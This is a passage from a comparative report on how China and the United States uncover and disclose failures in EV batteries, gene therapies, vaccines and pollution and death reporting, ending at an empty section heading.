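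That month, a different agency, the Korea Fair Trade Commission, fined Mercedes 11.2 billion won, more than a thousand times the proposed maximum, for the same kind of secrecy. Mercedes had given dealers sales guidelines suggesting that all its EQE and EQS models used cells from CATL, the world's largest battery maker. But four of the six EQE models and one of the seven EQS models used cells from a smaller Chinese company, Farasis, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Mercedes-Benz hit with $7.65M fine for allegedly burying battery maker*. The commission also referred the case to prosecutors.

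Buyers can learn only a limited amount about a car's safety from the name of its battery supplier. Police never found a defect in the battery that burned at Incheon. In the Li Auto Mega, which used CATL batteries, the problem was the coolant.

### New rules for batteries and doors

A battery pack that meets China's new standard, GB 38031-2025, should contain a failed cell even if nobody finds out why it failed. The 2020 version required a pack to hold off fire or explosion for five minutes after thermal runaway, which gave people time to get out. The new version does not allow the pack to burn or explode at all, according to IGARR's *New standard GB 38031-2025* (2025). In the test, the pack must stay below 60°C during at least two hours of observation, according to Tropical Hainan's *China Sets World's Toughest EV Battery Safety Standard*.

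The standard has seven tests for single cells and 17 for packs or whole systems. One new test strikes the bottom of the pack, and another checks the pack's safety after repeated fast charging. The strike test is relevant to past fires because investigators found a broken base plate after one of the Zeekr fires, and damage from below was one of the two possible causes at Incheon. New models have had to comply since 1 July 2026 and existing models have until 1 July 2027, according to EE Power's *No Fire, No Explosion Safety Standards for EV Batteries*. Batteries in cars already on the road do not have to be replaced.

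People also die in battery fires because they cannot get out. On 13 October 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 Ultra hit another car in Chengdu at 167 km/h, crossed the median and caught fire. Police suspected the driver of being drunk. Passersby tried but could not open the doors. City News Service's *Xiaomi SU7 Ultra Hit 203 km/h Before Fiery Fatal Crash* (2026) summarizes the forensic report, which found that the fire, not the impact, killed the driver. The crash crushed the battery, and high-voltage current entered the low-voltage circuit and cut off its power. The outside door handles stopped working because they were purely electronic. The only mechanical release was inside the car, at the bottom of a storage compartment. Another SU7 had burned after a crash that March.

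From 2027, China will require a mechanical release on every outside door handle. For existing cars, the regulator announced the country's largest vehicle recall on 21 August 2026, ten months after the Chengdu crash. Li and Park's *Tesla and others begin record vehicle recall in China* reported that Tesla, Xiaomi and seven other manufacturers recalled about 4.3 million cars, including 2.98 million Teslas. On the day of the announcement, NHTSA said no manufacturer had told it of plans for a similar recall in the United States, where it was still considering new standards.

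The recall covered nine competitors at once, including some whose cars had not been in the news, but the repair is modest. Owners get labels showing where the emergency releases are, and most also get a software update. Tesla's update lowers the windows automatically after a collision. But the windows need power, so the update may not help if a crash cuts the supply immediately, as it did in Chengdu. In that case, rescuers outside a car with no mechanical handle would still have to break the glass.

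### Speed, reach and explanation

| Case | Time to recall | Reach | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIO ES8, 2019 | About two months after the first fire | 4,803 cars | Pinched cable in the battery |
| Li Auto Mega, 2025 | 8 days after the fire | 11,411 cars, 97.5% repaired within five months | Corrosive coolant, announced before the final technical findings |
| Undeclared capacity cuts, China | No recall | Unknown | Often none, according to owners |
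| Chevrolet Bolt, 2020–21 | 20 months after the first confirmed fire, 79 days after GM began investigating | 50,932 cars at first, about 143,000 nine months later | Both defects, with a dated account of the inquiry |
| Mercedes EQE, Incheon, 2024 | No recall | Disclosure rules for cars on sale | Cause never found |
| Door releases, China, 2026 | 10 months after the Chengdu crash | About 4.3 million cars from nine manufacturers | Forensic findings, reported in the press |

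The gap between Li Auto's eight days and GM's 20 months exaggerates the difference between the two systems, because GM's problem was harder to trace. GM had to find a pattern in five confirmed fires among about 51,000 cars over 17 months, and the cause was a rare pair of defects inside a cell. Li Auto had one public fire and could identify the affected batch by its coolant. GM started from owners' claims and Li Auto from the fire and its own records, and neither company's account credits a government platform with the discovery.

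China's regulators had a clearer advantage in reach, since they could bring nine competitors into one recall and set one battery test for the whole industry. The American filings contain more detail, including the dates on which GM received claims, briefed the regulator and learned that its repair had failed. Li Auto named the faulty coolant within eight days, but it did not say when the coolant first caused a Mega to show a warning light or lose power, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company found the fault in a week or had seen signs of it for months.

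## What happened when gene therapies, gene editing and vaccines went wrong?

When a patient dies after an experimental treatment, doctors often can't tell at first whether the cause was the treatment, the disease or the patient's own immune system. This is harder than investigating a failed battery, which engineers can compare with thousands of identical ones. The researchers or manufacturers behind the treatment usually know the most, but they also want it to succeed.

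### Jesse Gelsinger and 652 late reports

Jesse Gelsinger had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a genetic disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and medication kept it under control. In September 1999, aged 18, he joined a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in the hope of helping others with the disease. Researchers infused his liver with an adenovirus, a type of cold virus, altered to carry a working copy of the faulty gene. His immune system reacted much more strongly than those of earlier participants, his organs failed, and he died four days later. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests of the therapy.

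The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, found several breaches of the trial's protocol. The ammonia in Gelsinger's blood had been above the trial's limit shortly before the infusion. The consent form did not mention the monkeys, and the researchers had not promptly reported serious liver reactions in earlier participants. If they had, the FDA might have paused the trial before Gelsinger was treated.

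Gelsinger's family sued. According to *Legal liabilities in research*, their complaint alleged that the university was to receive a stake in Genovo, the company sponsoring the trial, and that several physicians had large financial interests in the viruses. Gelsinger did not know the extent of these interests when he volunteered. The case settled, so no court established whether money had influenced the researchers' decisions. Lawsuits can expose failures, but they often settle before witnesses testify in public.

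The most important discovery after Gelsinger's death was that researchers in other trials had failed to report most serious adverse events on time. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, required them to report such events immediately. It learned of 691 in trials that used adenoviruses, of which researchers had reported only 39, or about 6 percent, on time. Many of the other 652 probably had nothing to do with the therapy, since an adverse event is any medical problem during a trial, whatever its cause. Without timely reports, though, the NIH could not check the events for a pattern.

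The FDA suspended the Pennsylvania institute's gene-therapy trials. In 2005, the university and a children's hospital in Washington together paid about $1 million to settle federal claims, without admitting wrongdoing. The NIH also had a committee that discussed gene-therapy trials in public, but the agency gradually withdrew this extra oversight. According to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, a review by the Institute of Medicine found that existing regulation was sufficient for most trials, and in 2016 the NIH limited the committee to unusual ones. In 2019, the NIH stopped reviewing individual gene-therapy trials and collecting separate safety reports on them.

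Other laboratories did learn from the science that an adenovirus could provoke a fatal immune reaction, and many switched to other viruses. Soon afterward, five children in trials of therapies that used a different type of virus developed leukemia, and one died. Researchers found that the therapeutic gene had inserted itself next to a gene that can cause cancer. They published the location, so other groups could check it in their own patients.

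### He Jiankui's edited babies

In 2016, the biophysicist He Jiankui began a project at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen to create babies resistant to HIV. He used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, to disable a gene called CCR5 in human embryos. The Chinese government had helped bring him back from the United States and fund his laboratory. Guidance from 2003 prohibited fertility clinics from using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, though it was unclear whether the guidance was legally binding.

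The project came to light because of a scientific journal's rules. *Nature* requires researchers to register a clinical trial publicly before they submit a paper about it. On 8 November 2018, after twin girls had been born, He Jiankui added his trial to an official Chinese registry. A reporter found the entry, and MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) revealed the project 17 days after the registration.

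*The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that He Jiankui's publicist listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening before it became public. The Stanford pediatrician Matthew Porteus spent more than half an hour telling He Jiankui why the experiment was wrong, and assumed he had dissuaded him. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello objected to the experiment and asked not to hear any more about it. In the reporting model, these scientists had little to gain by going public. They risked betraying a colleague's confidence, and they faced no legal penalty for staying silent.

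It is less clear what the hospital and the authorities knew. Seven members of a Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee appeared to have signed an approval form, but the hospital said the committee had never met to discuss the subject and someone had probably forged the signatures. The committee's chair had once been a director of He Jiankui's company. In a text message Cohen obtained, He Jiankui said he had discussed when to announce the births with "Mayor Xie". Two associates identified Xie as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district, who did not respond to Cohen's questions. The message suggests that a local official knew before the public did, but not that the central government knew.

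#### A closed trial and a leaked paper

Guangdong province announced its preliminary findings 57 days after the story broke. According to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019), He Jiankui had used a fake ethics certificate and recruited eight couples. He also had other people take the HIV-positive men's blood tests, because HIV carriers could not legally receive fertility treatment. The announcement did not name the investigators or include any documents.

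In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one suspended. The court closed the trial to the public, citing the families' privacy. It confirmed that a third edited baby had been born. It also found that doctors had implanted the embryos without knowing they were edited, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*.

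The verdict established guilt, but other laboratories also needed to know what had gone wrong with the editing. He Jiankui's data indicated that one fetus was a "mosaic", with different edits in different cells, so testing a few cells could not show what had happened in the rest. Neither *Nature* nor *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, published his paper. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019), an insider said the authorities had seized He's data. The magazine published excerpts from a leaked draft and experts' criticisms of it. Other scientists therefore learned about the technical flaws from He's own talk and the leaked draft.

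The American universities were not much more open. Stanford cleared three of its researchers without releasing details of its review. Rice University investigated Michael Deem, He Jiankui's former adviser, who had attended a meeting where couples consented to the trial. An update to Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* cites a 2022 report that Deem had regularly received data from the trial, which he denies. Both universities had reputations to protect, and no independent investigator could make them publish their findings.

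China made it a specific crime in 2021 to implant edited human embryos. He Jiankui's conviction had been for practicing medicine without a license.

### Falsified rabies vaccines

In July 2018, inspectors acting on a tip, reportedly from an employee, made an unannounced visit to Changchun Changsheng Biotechnology, China's second-largest maker of human rabies vaccine. On 15 July the national drug regulator announced that the company had falsified its production data. *China's practical wisdom* describes a fraud that had begun by 2014. Changsheng mixed batches of vaccine, changed the numbers or production dates of 184 batches, and made nine more from expired stock. It then destroyed production records, replaced memory cards from its surveillance cameras, and disposed of some hard disks.

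The government already tested vaccines before sale, but it checked the potency of only 5 to 10 percent of batches. *Reforms in China's Vaccine Administration* explains that Changsheng's substandard vaccines happened to fall outside the sample. Luck could explain this for the nine batches made from expired stock, since testers who chose one batch in ten at random would miss all nine 39 percent of the time. But even if they chose only one in 20, they would have about a 1 in 12,500 chance of missing all 184 altered batches. Testers probably checked some of these batches and passed them, because a potency test can't detect a false date. Only employees, or inspectors with access to the factory's records, could easily have found that part of the fraud.

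Changsheng had also sold substandard vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. *Assessing the impact of the 2018 Changchun Changsheng vaccine incident* describes this as one of two charges against the company. Regulators knew about the problem in November 2017, but the provincial authority did not announce its 3.4 million yuan fine until July 2018, after the rabies vaccine scandal broke.

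The penalties for the rabies vaccines were much larger. In October 2018, the authorities ordered Changsheng to pay 9.1 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion), nearly six times its 2017 revenue, and the company went bankrupt the next year. China then passed a separate vaccine law, which took effect in December 2019. It requires manufacturers to make vaccines traceable, allows fines of up to 50 times the value of counterfeit vaccines, and promises large rewards to employees who report serious violations by their employer. The rewards may do more than the fines to expose fraud, because a technician who saw managers falsify records can, unlike the managers, report it without confessing to a crime.

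### The leak in Lanzhou

In the summer of 2019, a state-owned factory in Lanzhou, in northwestern China, used expired disinfectant while making a livestock brucellosis vaccine. Live bacteria escaped in the factory's waste gas and infected people nearby. Brucellosis causes recurring fever and joint pain. It rarely kills, but it can become chronic if treated too late.

A veterinary research institute stood less than 500 meters from the factory. On 28 November 2019, two of its students tested positive, and the institute began looking for the source among its laboratory animals. Officials announced on 26 December that the bacteria had come from the factory. Local residents had been ill since September, and the leak would probably have taken longer to discover if the institute had not been able to test its own staff.

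The authorities then took much longer to disclose how many people the leak had infected. Caixin's *A Year On, a Quieter Outbreak Still Sickens Thousands in Northwest China* (2020) reported that by the end of February 2020, tests on about 20,000 people had found more than 3,000 infections. The government did not publish these results, though Covid-19 did not prevent it from doing so. It said the bacteria were harmless and would leave the body within six months, but several specialists told Caixin that those six months were the best time for treatment. Of 40 infected residents Caixin interviewed, nearly half still had symptoms a year later and only two had a formal diagnosis, though Covid-19 had made it harder to see a doctor.

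Caixin published its investigation on 14 September 2020. The next day, 292 days after the students tested positive, the city's health commission confirmed 3,245 infections, according to the National Health Commission's *Lanzhou provides compensation, treatment to brucella patients* (2020). Wider testing raised the total to 10,528 by the end of November. Lanzhou's officials knew the scale of the outbreak but kept quiet about it, so Wintrobe's argument about fear and ignorance does not explain the delay. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin's theory fits better, since Caixin exposed local officials and the government responded within a day.

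Caixin's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020) reported that the factory's owner had agreed to pay 80 million yuan in compensation, less than 1 percent of Changsheng's penalties. The first 3,244 people to sign agreements received about 7,450 yuan ($1,100) each. The authorities revoked the factory's license to make the vaccine.

#### Another outbreak a year later

A year after the Lanzhou announcement in December 2019, 61 of the 140 employees at a company in Chongqing that also made a live brucellosis vaccine tested positive. *Outbreak of occupational Brucella infection caused by live attenuated Brucella vaccine* found that workers had handled the bacteria in the open without protective covers. Because the immediate cause was different, the Chongqing company could have checked its disinfectant after the announcement and still had an outbreak. A wider review of how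 factories handled live bacteria might have prevented it.

The Chongqing investigators published their findings in a medical journal and identified the two workshops where the infections probably occurred. Less information is available about Lanzhou, even though far more people fell ill there. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) note a lack of official clinical data in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Doctors elsewhere would need those data to learn how well early treatment had worked.

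The United States has had a similar failure to share information. In April 1955, some batches of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California contained live virus, which left 164 people severely paralyzed and killed ten. The vaccine was withdrawn on 27 April, within weeks of its release. But Dhawan and colleagues describe another 37 polio cases linked to a vaccine from a different manufacturer, Wyeth. The report on those cases remained hidden from the public and the health authorities.

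### The Elevidys deaths

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. It uses an adeno-associated virus, which usually causes a weaker immune reaction than the adenovirus Gelsinger received. The FDA first approved Elevidys in 2023. A placebo-controlled trial in boys aged four to seven then failed to meet its main goal, but in June 2024 a senior FDA official overruled the agency's reviewers and widened the approval, according to the *Report of the multistakeholder drug development round table meeting*. The new approval included patients who could no longer walk. These patients are generally older than the boys in the trial, so the trial had provided little evidence about their risks.

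In March 2025, Sarepta Therapeutics announced that a 16-year-old who could not walk had died of liver failure after receiving its gene therapy, Elevidys. By January about 800 patients had received the treatment, according to *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy*. Sarepta announced a second death in June and stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who could not walk.

The third patient to die was a man in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy that used the same type of virus. Sarepta said it informed the FDA on 20 June. Investors and the public learned of the death from news reports about four weeks later, shortly after a company call about job cuts and a stronger safety warning for Elevidys. Executives had not mentioned the death on the call, and the chief executive later argued that it was not material to investors. Doctors who prescribed Elevidys also had no public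 notice of the death during those weeks, although it might have affected how closely they monitored their patients' livers.

On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused, then agreed three days later. The FDA soon let shipments resume for patients who could walk. In November, eight months after the first announced death, the FDA added its most prominent type of warning to the label. It also limited the treatment to patients aged four and older who could walk, and required weekly liver tests for at least three months, as *From molecular correction to functional rescue* reports.

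The earlier trials could have missed the danger. If the therapy kills one patient in 400, roughly the rate implied by two deaths among 800 patients, the chance of at least one death in a trial of 100 people is only 22 percent. It is lower still if the trial excludes the patients at greatest risk. Regulators therefore have to rely heavily on reports from doctors after approval.

Some of those reports are public. *Incidence, timing, and clinical significance of adverse immune events* counted 122 reports about Elevidys in the FDA's database, including 18 of liver damage from immune reactions. Outsiders can search the database without Sarepta's permission, though it can't show how many reactions doctors never reported. Some risks remain unexplained. *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy* mentions three heart-related deaths two to five years after treatment, but it was still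 unclear whether they were connected to the therapy.

Competitors can learn a lot from this record. *From molecular correction to functional rescue* compares harmful reactions across several companies' products and groups them by biological cause. For example, patients who are missing certain parts of the dystrophin gene can develop an immune reaction to the protein the therapy produces. Approved labels now exclude these patients, and a company developing a similar treatment can exclude them from its first trial.

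### Punishment and explanation

| Case | How it came to light | Punishment | What other laboratories could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelsinger, 1999 | His death prompted investigations | Suspended trials; about $1 million in federal settlements | The immune reaction, the protocol breaches and the scale of late reporting |
| He Jiankui, 2018 | Reporter found a trial registration | Prison and a fine of 3 million yuan | Editing flaws, mainly from a talk and a leaked paper |
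| Changsheng, 2018 | Reported tip and unannounced inspection | 9.1 billion yuan in penalties; new law | How the company falsified records |
| Lanzhou, 2019 | Tests at a neighboring institute; Caixin revealed the scale | Lost license; compensation | Expired disinfectant, but few clinical details |
| Elevidys, 2025 | Company announcements; news reports of the third death | Temporary halt and restricted use | Likely causes, patients at risk and monitoring advice |

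China punished two of its three failures much more severely than the United States punished either of its own. Harsh punishment might discourage frank explanations, but control over publication seems to better explain why some public accounts were more detailed than others. Changsheng had the harshest punishment of the Chinese cases and a detailed public account, while Lanzhou had the mildest punishment and a thin account. The authorities wanted to show how Changsheng had cheated, but a full account of Lanzhou would have exposed their own delay.

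The more useful American explanations came mostly from doctors and scientists who published in journals. The courts contributed little, and Stanford and Rice kept their findings private. The Chongqing paper suggests that medical journals can also provide useful explanations in China when investigators are free to publish.

### China's 2026 rules

China's new rules on experimental treatments took effect on 1 May 2026. The rules, set out in the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), cover new techniques that work on human cells or molecules, including embryo editing. Only top-grade hospitals may carry out the research. A hospital's scientific and ethics committees must both approve each study, and the hospital then has five working days to file it with the national health department. The department publishes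 basic information about the study and can suspend it.

These rules address several weaknesses that He Jiankui exploited. He worked at a university and used an approval from a hospital that denied giving it. A national official could now check a filing against the hospital's records. A researcher willing to forge an approval might not file at all, but the regulation also promises to reward and protect people who report violations, which could matter when 60 outsiders know or suspect what is happening.

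The incentives to report medical problems are weaker. If a patient has a severe reaction, the hospital must suspend the study while its ethics committee decides whether to continue. It must then report to the health department within five working days. A hospital that fails to report is fined only if it then ignores an order to do so, and the fine is at most 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). In the reporting model, a hospital that expects a long suspension has much more to lose by reporting than by waiting for someone to notice. Falsifying or hiding records can bring a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, and carrying out prohibited research can bring a fine of 10 million yuan or more.

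The regulation also lets some advanced therapies reach patients without the traditional registration from the drug regulator, according to Morgan Lewis' *China's Order 818* (2026). The health department approves them instead, supervises their use, and reassesses them if serious problems appear, so it may have to admit that its own approval was a mistake. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) reports that the department proposed further rules in April 2026, partly to stop institutions from using loopholes to profit from experimental treatments.

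The regulation requires health departments to publish filings, approvals, inspections and penalties, but its list of what to publish does not mention reports of severe reactions or their causes. If a cell therapy injured a patient in Guangzhou, a hospital in Chengdu using a similar technique could find out whether the first hospital had broken the rules, but might not find out what had made the patient ill.

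## How much do officials and companies under-report, and what reduces it?

The case histories so far cover only failures that someone discovered, which are not a fair sample of all failures. This selection bias can badly distort a comparison. If one country has 100 dangerous battery faults a year and discloses 80, while another has 200 and discloses 20, the second looks four times as safe even though it has twice as many faults.

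Some researchers detect under-reporting by comparing official figures with a second measure that officials don't control, such as satellite readings of smog or a count of deaths from all causes. Others look for sudden jumps in the reported figures that real events should not have caused. For companies, much of the best evidence comes from internal documents that courts and investigators forced them to hand over.

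### China's death ceilings

In 2004, China's central government began giving each province annual limits on accidental deaths, known as "death ceilings", with separate limits for different types of accident. Exceeding a limit hurt officials' chances of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared the deaths that provinces reported with these limits. Because accidents are partly a matter of luck, accurate totals should fall just above a limit about as often as just below it. Instead, far fewer provinces reported totals just above the limit than just below it, in every category.

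This is strong evidence of manipulation, but it doesn't show how many deaths officials hid. A province that reported 495 deaths may have left out ten or several hundred. Part of the break could also be real if officials who were close to the limit in November shut dangerous mines for the rest of the year.

The limits may have saved some lives as well. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that also tied city officials' promotions to safety, though the same officials supplied the figures. In provinces with such rules, fewer workers died at politically connected companies, but there was no similar difference at other companies. Regulators there had probably been ignoring violations by the connected companies.

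### Automated air monitors

China's central government also judged city leaders partly on air quality, while the cities' own environmental bureaus ran the monitors. In the early 2010s the central government began to automate the stations so that readings went straight to Beijing. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compares readings before and after the switch, which cities made on different dates. There was no reason to expect dirtier air on those dates, but reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particle pollution, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. If the automated readings were right, the earlier ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution, though some of the jump could reflect differences between instruments. Residents also began searching online more often for face masks and air filters, so the earlier,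 lower readings had probably stopped some people from protecting themselves.

Officials soon found ways to falsify the machines' readings. They sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government responded by hiring six private firms to run the stations. It paid the firms itself and assigned each one cities in several distant provinces, to keep them from growing close to local officials.

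*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) shows how cities got around this too. A city could not pay its monitoring firm for good readings, but it could hire the firm for other work. The probability that a city did this rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, from a base of 12.5 percent. According to slides for the paper, reported levels of PM2.5 (finer particles) then fell by 6 percent, while satellite readings did not change. The extra contracts came only from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

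The false readings also led officials to take fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against factories within 15 kilometers of a station, where a crackdown would have improved the readings most. By a rough calculation, these deals undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's benefit in the cities that made them. The estimate is uncertain because cities chose when to award contracts. Fisman and colleagues think this makes the effect look smaller than it was, since a firm hoping to win a contract might lower a city's readings in advance.

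Central officials caught some of the cheating. In Linfen, in the northern province of Shanxi, people tampered with six automatic stations more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018, according to China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data*. Detection took almost a year, even with live data from every station. The national monitoring center noticed the abnormal data, and the ministry sent inspectors. A court later sent five people to prison, including the city's former head of environmental protection, China Daily reported.

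Private competition did not solve the problem either. China opened environmental testing to companies in 2015, partly because an official thought local bureaus should not be "both an athlete and a referee". Caixin's *How A Corrupt Testing System Left Pollution Unchecked in China* (2019) found that the new companies competed on price, and falsifying data saved money. The environment ministry now relies more on satellites and AI to choose which sites to inspect. It made nearly 40 percent fewer site visits in 2025 and found problems on a larger share of them, according to Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026). Inspectors are probably choosing sites better, but these figures don't show how many polluters they never visited.

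### American monitors with days off

Some American stations measure air pollution only once every three, six or 12 days, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency published. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to measure pollution on the days between readings under the six-day schedule. The air was significantly worse on those days, especially when a city was at risk of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped time the cleaner air to match the monitoring schedule.

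An agency can also under-report pollution by switching off a monitor. Each station is allowed to miss up to 25 percent of its required readings each quarter, and in many states the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts pollution, so it can predict which days to skip. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021, *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*) first studied a Jersey City monitor that officials may have shut down deliberately during a 2013 traffic jam. That monitor took 33 percent fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters of monitors with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

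In September 2025, more than four years after Zou's paper, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* confirmed the general problem. It found that fine-particle pollution was about 4 percent higher when daily stations were offline and 9 percent higher on the off days of stations that ran every third day. Among the sites with worse air on their off days, 18 percent would have gone from meeting the federal standard to failing it if the missing pollution had counted. The inspectors found no proof of bad intent at any site. They recommended restricting access to the schedule and regularly checking the stations against other measurements, and the EPA agreed to do both.

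China's 35 percent and America's 4 to 9 percent measure different things, so the higher Chinese figure does not necessarily mean that under-reporting is worse there. The Chinese figure compares readings before and after automation, while the American one compares days with and without any official reading.

### Deaths from Covid-19

Covid-19 allows a more direct comparison between countries, because nearly all of them faced the disease and published a death count. On those official counts, autocracies seemed to protect their people better. A government can lower its count without inventing numbers, for instance by including only patients who died in a hospital or had tested positive before they died. Hiding the deaths altogether is harder, so researchers look at excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years.

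Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, compared official and excess Covid-19 death rates in 93 countries with usable death records between March 2020 and December 2021. They adjusted for differences in wealth, age, vaccination, infections and government effectiveness. More democratic countries had higher official death rates but, if anything, lower excess death rates. Compared with the most democratic countries, the most autocratic ones under-reported by an extra 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people per month, or 6,350 deaths a month in a country of 50 million.

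Excess deaths can differ from reported Covid-19 deaths even when officials report honestly. They include people who avoided hospitals and died of something else, and they are lowered by the many influenza deaths that social distancing prevented. The sample of 93 countries also leaves out many poor autocracies that lack good records. Neumayer and Plümper found a smaller difference when they added countries for which the World Health Organization (WHO) had estimated total deaths. But the WHO's model used official Covid-19 counts as one input, so a government that under-reported also lowered the estimate used to check its count.

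Karlinsky and Shayo (2026), in *Manipulation of information in times of crisis*, estimate that between 45 and 55 percent of the 134 governments they studied misreported Covid-19 deaths. Together, the countries reported 5.08 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the real number was about 12.47 million. Poor diagnosis and record-keeping cannot account for most of the gap. Misreporting was worse where governments faced fewer constraints, in countries with a communist past, and in countries that held elections during those two years. An approaching election gives a government a reason to hide deaths, even though voters can punish it for doing so.

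Local journalists obtained some of the underlying death records through freedom-of-information laws, according to Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World's Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions*. This is direct evidence of the press exposing what a government left out. However, Karlinsky and Shayo did not claim that constraints on government caused the better reporting. The political scientists Knutsen and Kolvani argue that honest reporting depends on both democracy and a capable state, since a government cannot publish deaths that its officials never recorded.

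#### China after Zero Covid

China's largest wave came after the period these studies cover. Strict controls kept deaths low until December 2022, when the government lifted the controls and about nine in ten people caught the virus within weeks. The authorities reported roughly 81,000 hospital deaths up to 30 January 2023. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four national estimates of excess deaths, which ranged from 0.71 million to 1.87 million. The official figure excluded deaths at home, so some of the difference comes from its narrower definition.

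The national estimates are rough because researchers had no access to national death records. Some counted internet searches for words connected with death. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* used obituaries from three universities with about 47,000 current and retired employees, and produced the highest of the four estimates, with an uncertainty range of 0.71 to 4.43 million. The most reliable evidence comes from two Chinese studies of much smaller areas, which used official death registers from Shanghai. They found about 2.5 times the expected number of deaths in one unnamed town and 2.7 times in one unnamed district.

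### How Wuhan bypassed the reporting system

After officials concealed cases of SARS in 2003, China's government built an online network that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the national disease-control center. This should have prevented local officials from hiding another outbreak. In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began seeing patients with an unexplained pneumonia, the kind of illness the network was built to report.

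Steven Lee Myers reported in *The New York Times* in March 2020 that the hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept the cases out of the network. National officials learned of the outbreak after someone leaked two internal documents online at the end of December. Wuhan police then reprimanded the eye doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues in a private chat.

The network removed the technical need for local approval, but doctors still worked for hospitals that answered to local officials. Unlike an automatic air monitor, which sends its readings even if the mayor objects, the network relied on doctors deciding to enter cases. At least until the leak, Wuhan was a better example than Lanzhou of Wintrobe's argument that fear keeps leaders ignorant. After the leak, the central government knew about the outbreak, but information still came out slowly. Chinese laboratories had sequenced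 the virus by the first days of January, but nobody published the sequence until 11 January.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

Subordinates at private companies can also hide bad news. In the early 2000s, GM approved an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could move the key out of position, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that engineers had known about the stalling for about a decade. They treated it as an inconvenience because they did not realize the switch also disabled the airbags, and in 2005 they rejected several repairs, partly because of cost.

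In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger switch but left the part number unchanged. Investigators at the company later thought that old and new cars had the same switch, so they could not explain why the airbags failed only in older ones. GM's writing rules added to the problem, because a 2008 presentation advised employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "dangerous" and to write "does not perform to design" instead.

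The parents of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, sued GM, and in 2013 their engineer discovered the change by taking apart switches of different ages and comparing them. GM settled with the family confidentially that September but did not begin the recall until February 2014. It eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars. The lawsuit exposed the defect, but the confidential settlement could have kept it hidden from other owners.

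GM at first linked 13 deaths to the faulty ignition switch. Its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths, though it required less proof than a court would have. US law requires manufacturers to report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. Prosecutors said some GM employees knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could stop airbags from deploying, nearly two years before the recall. GM agreed in 2015 to pay $900 million to settle the criminal case.

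### Waiting for a rival to go first

In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) looked for patterns in the timing of 3,117 American car recalls between 1966 and 2013. About 73 percent came in clusters that followed another recall. A cluster lasted 34 days on average, and the company that started it suffered a stock-market penalty up to 67 percent larger than the penalties for companies that followed. Carmakers therefore have a financial reason to delay a recall until a rival has gone first and drawn the worst publicity.

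Some of the clusters could have other explanations, such as a shared supplier or new pressure from the regulator. The study also measures when recalls happened, not how long companies had known about each defect. *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert et al., 2017) came closer to measuring this by examining 381 recalls that followed federal investigations. Companies took longer to recall cars when the problem was more severe. Investors punished the delay, but evidently not enough to prevent it.

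#### Rewards, publicity and lawsuits

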